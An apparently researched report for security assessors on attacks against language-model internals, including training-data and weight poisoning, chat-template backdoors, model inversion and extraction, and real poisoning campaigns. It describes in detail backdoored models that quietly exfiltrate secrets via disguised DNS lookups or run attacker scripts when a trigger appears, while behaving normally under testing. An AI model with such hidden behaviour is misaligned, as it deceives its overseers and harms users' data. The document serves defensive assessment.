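# Attacks on the internals of deployed language models: weight poisoning, model inversion and representation-level attacks, and how feasible they are

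## What a model-layer attack is and what access each kind needs

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, a word or part of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Companies run these models in chatbots, search tools and coding assistants, and increasingly as agents, which act by calling other software. A model-layer attack targets the data the model learned from, its weights, or the numbers it computes while it runs, rather than the text and software around the model. Such attacks include planting hidden behaviour in the weights, recovering private data that the model has learned, and copying the model.

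Whether any of these attacks threatens a particular deployment depends first on the attacker's access. Someone who can only type questions into a website has far fewer options than someone who publishes the model file the website runs.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to summarise the morning's email. The software around the model, often called the harness, gathers the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's message, the emails, and a list of tools the model may use. A short program called the chat template joins these into one string and adds markers showing where each speaker begins. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model handles as numbers.

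The markers matter because a language model has no built-in notion of who is speaking (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). Everything arrives in one stream, so a sentence inside one of the emails can work as a command. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

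Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers. Dozens of layers transform those lists in turn, each layer applying its own weights and mixing in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate results are the activations. From the activations at the last position, one more multiplication produces the logits, a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

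pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T, the temperature, sets how often the serving software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

A user normally sees only the sampled tokens, each of which is one draw from the distribution. Some interfaces also return probabilities, which reveal much more because the full distribution consists of tens of thousands of precise numbers. The logarithm of pᵢ is zᵢ / T minus a term that is the same for every token, so a caller who receives the probabilities learns the differences between the logits. The logits are computed directly from the final activations and the last weight matrix.

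Sometimes the generated text is a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The model returns the call as data, and the harness executes it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes this division of labour in a study of a malicious agent model. The harness's permissions therefore limit the damage a bad model can do.

Outsiders can write into the emails at the start of this path, and those with an account can read the tokens at the end and perhaps the probabilities. Changing the template requires control of the files that ship with the model. Reading or changing the activations requires access to the machine where the model runs.

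### The life of a model

Most opportunities for a model-layer attack come before anyone sends the model a request. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides a system's life into eight stages. The first four produce the model: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, and packaging and supply chain. The other four involve the system around it: retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool execution, and deployment and maintenance.

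In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token of a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, which is more text than anyone could read. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains behind them and put new content there before the developer downloads it.

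The developer then fine-tunes the model on much smaller and more carefully chosen data, first on example answers and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The data often comes from many paid or volunteer contributors, any of whom could be hostile.

The result is a checkpoint, a saved file or set of files that holds the weights. A company with a closed model keeps its checkpoints in its own storage. Fogel and colleagues describe how developers of open-weight models typically release full-precision weights, which other people then compress and repackage into formats that run on ordinary hardware. In April 2026 the largest public hub, Hugging Face, held more than 1.8 million files in the most popular of these formats, across roughly 180,000 repositories. A team that downloads one of these files is trusting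 the repackager as well as the original developer.

Finally, an operator loads the checkpoint into a serving machine's memory and occasionally replaces it with a newer one. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a 2026 paper on deployed applications, lists three ways to poison a live model at this stage: compromising the update channel, tampering with the runtime environment, and compromising the registry that stores the model files.

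### Model-layer and application-layer attacks

The same theft can happen at either layer. Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog, a software-security company, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, using a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. If the context on the first turn of a conversation indicates that the model can use a command line, the altered model issues a command that reads a secret from its environment and sends it out disguised as routine domain-name lookups. It then answers the user normally. The model does not attempt the theft in plain chat, where a cautious buyer would probably test it. Training took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max computer. The altered model behaved as the researchers intended in all 45 combinations of tool format and sandbox condition, and the unmodified model did nothing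 similar in 24 comparison runs.

That is a model-layer attack, because the malicious instruction sits in the weights. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2025 application-layer attack with much the same result, in which a single email caused a production assistant to leak data without anyone clicking on anything. That attack was a prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in text that the model processed and the weights had not been tampered with.

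A filter might catch the email, but no message in the JFrog conversation contains anything to catch. However, the JFrog attack depends on more conditions. The email attacker needs only an address, while the altered model is harmless until somebody downloads it, connects it to a command line and leaves a secret within reach.

Some attacks are close to the line between the model layer and the application layer. Fogel and colleagues altered the chat template bundled with a model, without changing the weights, so that a chosen phrase in the user's message made the template insert hidden instructions. Across eighteen models, this cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present and had no measurable effect otherwise. The altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. This counts as an application-layer attack because the weights are unchanged, but it arrives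 inside the model file and requires the same access as poisoning the weights. Checking the weights of a downloaded model is therefore not enough to establish that the download is safe.

Steering is a model-layer attack because it changes the model's activations while the model runs, though it leaves the stored weights unchanged. The steering attack in *Amnesia* (2026) assumes that the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can rewrite its internal state at will.

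A third awkward case is text that attackers compute using a model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe how strings optimised against open-weight models also break the safeguards of closed ones. Finding these strings requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the model's weights and activations. But the attacker then types the string into a chat window, so the attack belongs to the application layer.

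### Three meanings of "inversion"

Researchers use "model inversion" for several attacks that extract different things, so saying that someone has "inverted" a model means little without saying what they extracted.

Model inversion originally meant recovering information about a model's training data. Early attacks on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, reconstructed a typical member of a category. Vassilev and colleagues note that the result resembles the training examples without reproducing any of them. Language models, however, memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word. NIST calls recovering this text "training data extraction".

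The target can also be a hidden prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines language model inversion as recovering prompts from a model's outputs. In one of its two settings, several computers each hold some of the model's layers, and whoever runs the last one sees an answer and tries to work out what another person asked. In the other, an ordinary user of a web service sends many queries and reconstructs the operator's system prompt from the replies. Neither prompt has to have been in the training data. NIST classifies the theft of system instructions as prompt extraction.

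The last use of the word is for recovering the model's weights, or building a working equivalent of the model from its answers. This is usually called model extraction, which is the better name. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) class inversion and training-data extraction as attacks that go from model to data, and model extraction as one that goes from model to model. Usage varies, though, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) counts the recovery of training data as a form of model extraction, on the grounds that the data is the source of what the model has learned.

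Distinguishing these attacks matters because they have different victims (people in the dataset, users or operators, or the model's owner) and need different defences. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence the result, protects against reconstruction of training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee against model extraction. It also does not protect a password that an operator has pasted into a system prompt.

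### Six levels of access

The least demanding way to change a model's weights is to contribute training data, by publishing web pages, rating answers or supplying examples. The attacker cannot control what the developer filters out, and cannot easily test the result before release. Supplying enough poisoned data may be easier than it sounds, since experiments have found that the number of poisoned documents required stays nearly constant as models grow.

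Writing to a checkpoint is a far more direct way to change a model. Anyone who publishes or repackages the model can do it, and so can an intruder who gains write access to the stored files. The changes can be tiny. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes backdoors that alter six neurons in a 27-billion-parameter model.

An attacker reaches the serving machine by running code on it or by getting close enough to its hardware to interfere with its memory. The attacker can then alter weights after the operator has checked the weights file, or change activations as the model computes them.

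Querying for text is what every user can do. Querying for probabilities depends on the interface, and an operator can switch it off.

Anyone can read the weights of an open-weight model, but reading a closed model's weights requires theft or a successful extraction. Someone who downloads a public model can study it and rehearse attacks on it, but this read access does not let them change the copy that somebody else is serving.

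NIST divides the same kinds of access slightly differently. Its 2025 edition, the latest final version, lists four capabilities for an attacker on generative AI. *Training data control* matches the first level above. *Model control* is the ability to modify parameters, including through a public fine-tuning interface. *Query access* covers both text and probabilities, though NIST notes that interfaces vary in how much they return. *Resource control* is the ability to change documents that the model will read at run time, which is all the access that indirect prompt injection needs.

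The edition separates data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the parameters. "Weight poisoning" covers the malicious weights that result from either. The edition also distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the system fully, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing beyond its answers, with a gray area between. Its detailed definitions include the training data in white-box knowledge. By that standard, someone attacking a typical open-weight model is in the gray area because they have the weights but don't know the training data, though most papers would call the attack white-box.

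The NIST taxonomy has two gaps that matter for an assessor. Its 2025 index of attacks has no entry for steering, and it leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity, so someone who works only from the NIST list could overlook the serving machine entirely. NIST (2026) released a public draft of a newer edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions had "AI", which matters when searching for it.

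The table below crosses the six levels with four common deployments. Each cell gives the attacks that are possible at all, however unlikely.

| Access | Closed model behind an interface | Closed model with customer fine-tuning | Self-hosted open-weight model | Model trained in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing training data | Data poisoning through sources that the provider collects | The same, plus poisoning of the customer's fine-tuning data | Data poisoning of the original developer's sources and of any local fine-tuning data | Data poisoning at every stage of training |
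| Writing to a checkpoint | Weight poisoning, only from inside the provider's systems | The same for the base model; anyone controlling the customer's account can retrain the customer's version | Weight poisoning by any publisher or repackager of the model or an adapter, or by an intruder in local storage | Weight poisoning by insiders and intruders, and by the publisher of any downloaded starting model |
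| Reaching the serving machine | Memory tampering, steering and theft of weights, only from inside the provider's systems | The same | Memory tampering and steering by insiders and intruders; theft matters only for locally changed weights | Memory tampering, steering and theft of weights by insiders and intruders |
| Querying for text | Recovery of prompts and training data; imitation of the model | The same, plus recovery of the customer's fine-tuning data | Recovery of prompts and local fine-tuning data; imitation matters only for locally changed weights | Recovery of prompts and training data; imitation of the model |
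| Querying for probabilities | If offered: the same attacks with more information per query, and partial extraction of weights | If offered: the same | If exposed: better recovery of prompts and local fine-tuning data | If exposed: the same attacks with more information per query, and partial extraction of weights |
| Reading the weights | Nothing without an earlier theft or extraction | Nothing without an earlier theft or extraction | White-box study and rehearsal by anyone, including a search for the base model's training data | Nothing without an earlier theft or extraction |

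The attacks in the top three rows of the first column are possible against a closed model, but they happen on the provider's premises, so the customer can do little except rely on the provider's security. Fine-tuning gives that customer a new dataset to protect, which an attacker could poison before training or recover afterwards. Self-hosting gives the operator control of the serving machine, but it also lets anyone with an account on a model hub attempt the attacks in the checkpoint row. Many in-house training projects start from a downloaded model and so carry the risks in the open-weight column, even though in-house training looks the most self-contained.

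The rows are also linked. Vassilev and colleagues observe that attackers often extract a model as a step towards other attacks, since a good enough copy gives a black-box attacker something closer to white-box access.

### Questions to ask of a demonstration

Research papers on these attacks report high success rates, usually honestly, but the rates may not carry over to a given deployment. The first thing to check is what access the experiment assumed. Ye and colleagues assume white-box access because companies such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish the weights of models that they also offer as web services. That reasoning is fair for those services but doesn't apply to a model whose weights are secret. The type of access also affects whom an attacker can hurt. A person who steers a private copy of an open model can get forbidden answers out of it. To affect anyone else's answers, that person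 would have to reach the machine that serves those answers or get others to run the altered copy.

The models tested were also small. The JFrog experiment used an 8-billion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and Ye and colleagues worked mainly with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Academics often use small models because they are cheap to train and easy to inspect. A result on a small model shows that the mechanism exists, but it is weaker evidence about a frontier model many times larger. It could understate or overstate the risk, because a bigger model may have more capacity to hide a backdoor but may also have had far more safety training.

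Studies of these attacks often measure a stand-in for the harm. In the comparisons by Ye and colleagues, an earlier method for recovering system prompts scored about 91 out of 100 for similarity to the true prompts but reproduced none of them exactly. That result would worry a company whose product is its prompt, but it would matter much less if the concern were a password in the text. Haryati and Zychlinski used a stricter test, counting a theft only when they could rebuild the secret from the receiving server's records. This was justified because in 5 of 25 runs the command timed out on the victim's side after the query had already gone out. Even so, the secret was a dummy they had planted for the test.

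An assessor should ask whether the effect of anything planted in a model will last, because operators fine-tune, compress, merge and replace models. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors persisted through a downstream user's fine-tuning and through additional safety training, so later training does not guarantee a clean model. Other attacks are easier to remove. Reloading a clean checkpoint removes a change made only in a running model's memory, and restoring the original chat template removes a malicious one.

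The last question is whether the attack was carried out on a live service. Haryati and Zychlinski worked entirely in a laboratory, on a deployment they had built. Fogel and colleagues went further, running their altered templates inside real agent software and submitting the files to Hugging Face's scanners, though without real victims. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it takes control over training, and the cases they record, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, involve systems that kept learning from outside input after release. An attacker can't poison a language model served from a fixed checkpoint this way unless its operator collects users' feedback and trains the next version on it.

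## Judging whether poisoned training data can reach a model

To poison a model through its data, an attacker must get text into the training set. The assessor has to estimate who can do this and how much text they would need.

Researchers long measured the amount of poisoned data as a share of all the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, and much later work builds on them. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are fairly safe, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply proportionally more. For the 11-trillion-token training run mentioned earlier, 0.1% would be 11 billion tokens, about as much text as 80,000 novels.

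### Lapsed domains and well-timed edits

In the early 2020s, researchers wrote hundreds of papers on the effects of poisoned training data, assuming that an attacker could alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an outsider could insert data into a large dataset.

One way to poison training data is to buy domains that a dataset links to. Many collections of captioned images were only lists of web addresses, and domains come up for sale when their owners stop paying for them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would often buy control of 0.01% of such a dataset. They bought several lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, returned only error messages, and monitored the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have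 poisoned.

The other method exploits the timing of snapshots. Volunteers usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and the copying software visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot permanently, even if volunteers quickly revert it on the live site.

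Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains this way. In a dataset of about 3 million images, the one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator serving adverts. They found no malicious case in a much larger dataset, LAION-400M. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted checksums, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed since the maintainer listed it, but three datasets released after the warning did not include them.

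By 2023 it was clear that an outsider with very little money could poison a small fraction of a dataset, but much less clear whether that would affect a large language model.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the percentage assumption in what were then the largest poisoning experiments on pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the best ratio for a fixed computing budget, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of size and data, the team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each version with three random seeds (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

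The poison was meant to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. Each document began like a normal one, then contained the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the connection writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable:

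perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of N tokens. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and treated a perplexity increase of more than 50 as visible damage.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not take hold at any size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

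250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-weight model. The share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about as well. The documents total 420,000 tokens, about the length of three novels.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts that help explain the threshold. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the effect begins to climb steeply only after the model has trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so a run with 100 in total ends just too soon.

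Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on their set-up. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints, and resumed its training from the halfway point with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. It made little difference whether the poison arrived early or late in pretraining. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. However, a real attacker's documents would rarely be packed so closely.

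Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor but had not removed it after at least 1,700 more steps. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned data had originally been mixed in, and the team had too few cases to explain why.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended behaviour. One model they examined closely, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it.

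Souly and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface. The German-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a curve fitted to the results, the required number grows with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises log log n only from about 1.9 to 2.4. They warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so extrapolating far from the curve is unreliable.

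The order of the data mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights, also mattered. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate tested to 90 at the lowest.

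### What survives later training

The well-known figure of 250 documents is easy to overinterpret. The main experiment planted about the simplest backdoor possible, one that makes a model output random text. An attacker could cause a nuisance by putting the trigger on a web page to disable any backdoored model that reads it, but the backdoor doesn't steal anything. The 72 models also had no post-training, so the experiment could not show whether the backdoor would have reached a finished product.

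Souly and colleagues ran a small test of that with the German-switching backdoor. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 corrective examples (German questions with English answers) sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate, and 100 or more brought it below 30%. Similar training brought it nearly to zero in Pythia. But the corrective examples targeted the exact behaviour the poison had planted, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor could only do that by luck.

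Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then trained each further to act as an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. This further training used only clean data, included safety examples and ended with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, this one fixed command lets them do almost anything on the victim's machine.

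They tried two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which occurs naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to send the agent anything. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command once all the clean training was done.

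| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of terminal tasks, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models. The most effective poison was also hard to spot because it was technical prose stating the malicious rule as fact. Mock conversations that acted out the rule reached a success rate of only 3.2% in the 4-billion-weight model, even with the file-path trigger.

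The 92.7% is how often the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts, not how often it does so on a single attempt. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure. The difference hardly matters for an agent that meets the trigger many times a day, but it matters in comparisons with studies that count single attempts.

The attack also used far more than 250 poisoned documents, with about 500,000 in the training data at the 0.1% rate. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run with the rare-string trigger. Those 2,500 short documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably planted gibberish, so a working command seems much harder to plant. However, the low-rate runs all used the rare string, and the file-path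 trigger may well work better at those rates.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, since the attack's success rose with model size in every configuration. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so the larger models also had less training relative to their size. A frontier model has many times more weights and trains on many times more clean text, and nobody has published a test of this backdoor under those conditions.

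*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from a larger model. The researchers poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to favour one company over a rival, with no trigger. At a poison share of 0.1%, the largest model's preference for the attacker's company rose by 19 percentage points after pretraining, and clean fine-tuning cut that increase to 2.6 points. The largest model kept under 15% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%.

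The results are compatible if later training mainly removes behavior that the new data contradicts. Ordinary chat data contains many comparisons and recommendations that can contradict a general preference for one brand, but a clean dataset has very little about what to do when one company's name appears in a file path. Hu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own result, although neither team tested it directly. If this explanation is right, safety training offers the least protection against narrow backdoors with unusual triggers, which are the ones a serious attacker would choose.

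### The open web as a way in

Getting poisoned documents into the training dataset may be harder than writing them. Anthropic argues that attackers were always limited more by their ability to get data included than by the number of documents they needed, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues put a figure on access for one route, comments under web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers build their datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in the archived copies with their own text and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open dataset. About 72% of the planted comments survived the step that strips a page down to its main text. Of those, 5.5% got through the filters for form, language and quality.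 Multiplying the stages gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, and the attacker could skip them with almost no effort. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which ordinary spam software could handle. By the same arithmetic, the 2,500 documents of the weakest command backdoor would require about 63,000 comments, and the 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result would require more than 12 million.

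These estimates are probably too favourable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live sites, so they did not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would remove. Their comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers also now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which can filter out poison by accident. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison, the kind used in the backdoor with the lowest known threshold, but kept about two thirds of false claims written in natural prose.

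Attackers cannot poison training data by placing adverts on thousands of sites, because crawlers like Common Crawl's save each page before its adverts load.

An attacker who targets a particular source could do better than one who posts random comments. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 work that well-timed edits could reach up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but 6.5% of an encyclopedia with millions of articles is still far more than 250 documents. Edits on that scale would be conspicuous, but a few hundred might not be.

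### Contractors, users and agents

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and the experiments above suggest that dozens or hundreds of bad examples can be enough, but strangers cannot write to these datasets. An attacker has to get a job with a labelling contractor, sell data to the developer or publish a dataset that the developer decides to use. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practical side of poisoning fine-tuning data much less than that of web poisoning.

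A buyer can inspect a small dataset more closely than a web crawl, but it helps to know what to look for. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used an emotional writing style as the trigger instead of a fixed word or phrase. They rewrote 364 instructions, 1% of a fine-tuning set, in a strongly emotional tone and attached the attacker's chosen response. In four models with about 7 billion weights, the attack success rate was above 98%, and it stayed high after the team applied filters that look for suspicious words. The drawback for the attacker is that an ordinary user who writes in the same tone could set off the backdoor and expose it.

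User feedback is easier to supply because anyone with an account can rate answers. A developer may train on those ratings, but their effect is less direct, because the developer typically uses them to train a separate model that scores answers and then trains the main model to score well. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr showed that poisoned ratings can plant a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. But Souly and colleagues point out that work on post-training attacks often reports percentages, so it is hard to say how many accounts an attacker would need on a service with millions of users. An assessor should ask the provider whether it trains on ratings from the public and whether anyone reviews them first.

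Recordings of agents at work, known as traces, are a newer source of training data. Developers let a strong model carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, record each observation and action, and fine-tune a cheaper model on the traces. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such traces so that the resulting agent would send a user's private information to an outside server. They used two standard test environments, one where an agent handles retail customers with a set of tools and one where it works on websites.

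With the retail agent, 40 poisoned traces among roughly 4,000 had no effect and 80 had almost none, but 100 produced an attack success rate of 97%. The web agent needed at least 225 poisoned samples for any effect, and 454, or 1% of the data, produced a 99% success rate. The poisoned agents did their real work as well as clean ones. In the retail setting, the attack worked equally well on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then raised the retail agent's task success from 35% to 45% but left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%. This fits the idea that training removes behavior it contradicts, because the reward depended only on finishing the task, and an agent can finish the task and still leak the data.

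Boisvert and colleagues also showed that an attacker can poison traces without supplying any. They hid instructions in web pages and in the output of a tool that the trace-collecting model used. That model followed some of them, and its recordings went into the dataset. The cheaper model trained on that dataset learned to follow them too, so the prompt injection led to a lasting change in another model's weights. Because the trigger in this test was the injected text itself, they checked whether the finished agent was simply falling for a prompt injection by trying the same text on agents without the poisoned training. It worked 17% of the time in the retail setting and 41% on the web, compared with 100% and 92% after training on poisoned traces.

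Screening the datasets with four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, helped little. None caught more than 8% of the traces that a malicious supplier had poisoned directly, and the most sensitive one flagged about half of the clean retail traces because they contained addresses and card numbers. The best result was on the web traces with hidden instructions, where one guard model caught 69% with no false alarms. That still left more than 370 poisoned samples, well above the 225 at which the web backdoor first appeared.

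The table compares the entry points. The amounts come from different backdoors and models, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

| Entry point | Cost to the attacker | Filtering it meets | Amount that worked in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web comments | Spam software and about 25 posted comments per surviving document | Moderation, text extraction, then filters for form, language and quality | 250 long documents for gibberish; about 500,000 short ones for a reliable command |
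| Lapsed domains and timed edits | From about $60 a year for domains; only effort for edits | Checksums or delayed snapshots where maintainers use them, then any filters the developer applies | As for web comments |
| Contractor or purchased data | A job, a contract or a convincing public dataset | Whatever review the buyer does; word filters miss triggers based on style | Roughly 50 to 400 examples |
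| User feedback | Accounts on a service that trains on ratings | The provider's selection of ratings | No comparable count |
| Agent traces from a supplier | A contract or a public upload | Guard models, which caught under 8% | 100 traces for a retail agent; 454 samples for a web agent |
| Pages or tools that a trace-collecting agent visits | Control of one page or tool on its route | Automatic ranking of traces, then guard models, which caught between 0% and 69% | 200 traces for a retail agent; 1,242 samples for a web agent |

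For an organisation that fine-tunes its own agents, the bottom rows deserve more attention than the top ones. The web attacks need a large volume of poisoned data, which has to get past a large developer's filters, and their effect has to survive months of further training. A hundred poisoned traces only have to get past the organisation's own checks, and little training follows that could weaken their effect. The same concern applies to anyone who starts from a downloaded model with a backdoor, which Boisvert and colleagues found can survive fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

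### Attempts on the open web

People are already trying to influence training data, though the known campaigns are cruder than the laboratory attacks. The best documented is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, many of them machine translations. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to shape language models' answers. Its audit found the network's content in Common Crawl, along with "further signs of LLM ingestion". DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) used data on Wikipedia articles that linked to the network's sites, which matters because developers tend to trust Wikipedia as a source.

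Developers discard most of Common Crawl, so a page in the archive may still not reach a model. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed more than nine tenths of the pages with comments. But the Pravda network owns its websites, so it doesn't have to get past moderators, and its articles look like news, which a quality filter may well accept.

Reports of chatbots repeating the network's claims are harder to interpret, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article published that morning without any change to its weights. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. The headline refers to training data, but NewsGuard's own description refers to the data that chatbots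 retrieve. The answer is equally wrong for the user either way, but an operator can block a website from search results immediately, while removing its influence from the weights may require a new model.

Opponents of AI have started their own poisoning campaigns. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty code. When it launched in January 2026, it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether developers would filter the code out. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that discusses and spreads such material. Its leading example is a false report of Donald Trump's death, which appeared in the AI summary of the search engine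 DuckDuckGo. This is again a search product summarising what it found, so it is weak evidence about training.

None of these reports shows that a campaign changed the weights of a production model. A better test would be to ask a model, with search switched off, about claims that appear only on the planted pages, and compare its answers with those of a version trained before the campaign began. This would work only for propaganda, which is meant to appear in everyone's answers. A backdoor has no effect until someone supplies the trigger, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that nobody has planted one.

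## Backdoors planted in a model's weights before deployment

An attacker who can write to a checkpoint avoids the data filters and can test a backdoor before releasing it. An assessor therefore has to ask who could have changed the file after the original developer's last training step and before the operator loaded it.

### Who could have written to the file

Several people may have modified a downloaded model before it reaches the user. One person might fine-tune the developer's release, another might merge the result with a different model, and a third might quantize it, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Microsoft's researchers note in *Lazare, veni foras* that the checkpoint behind a self-hosted agent is often one of these modified copies. A checksum can confirm that a download matches the file its publisher posted, but that doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

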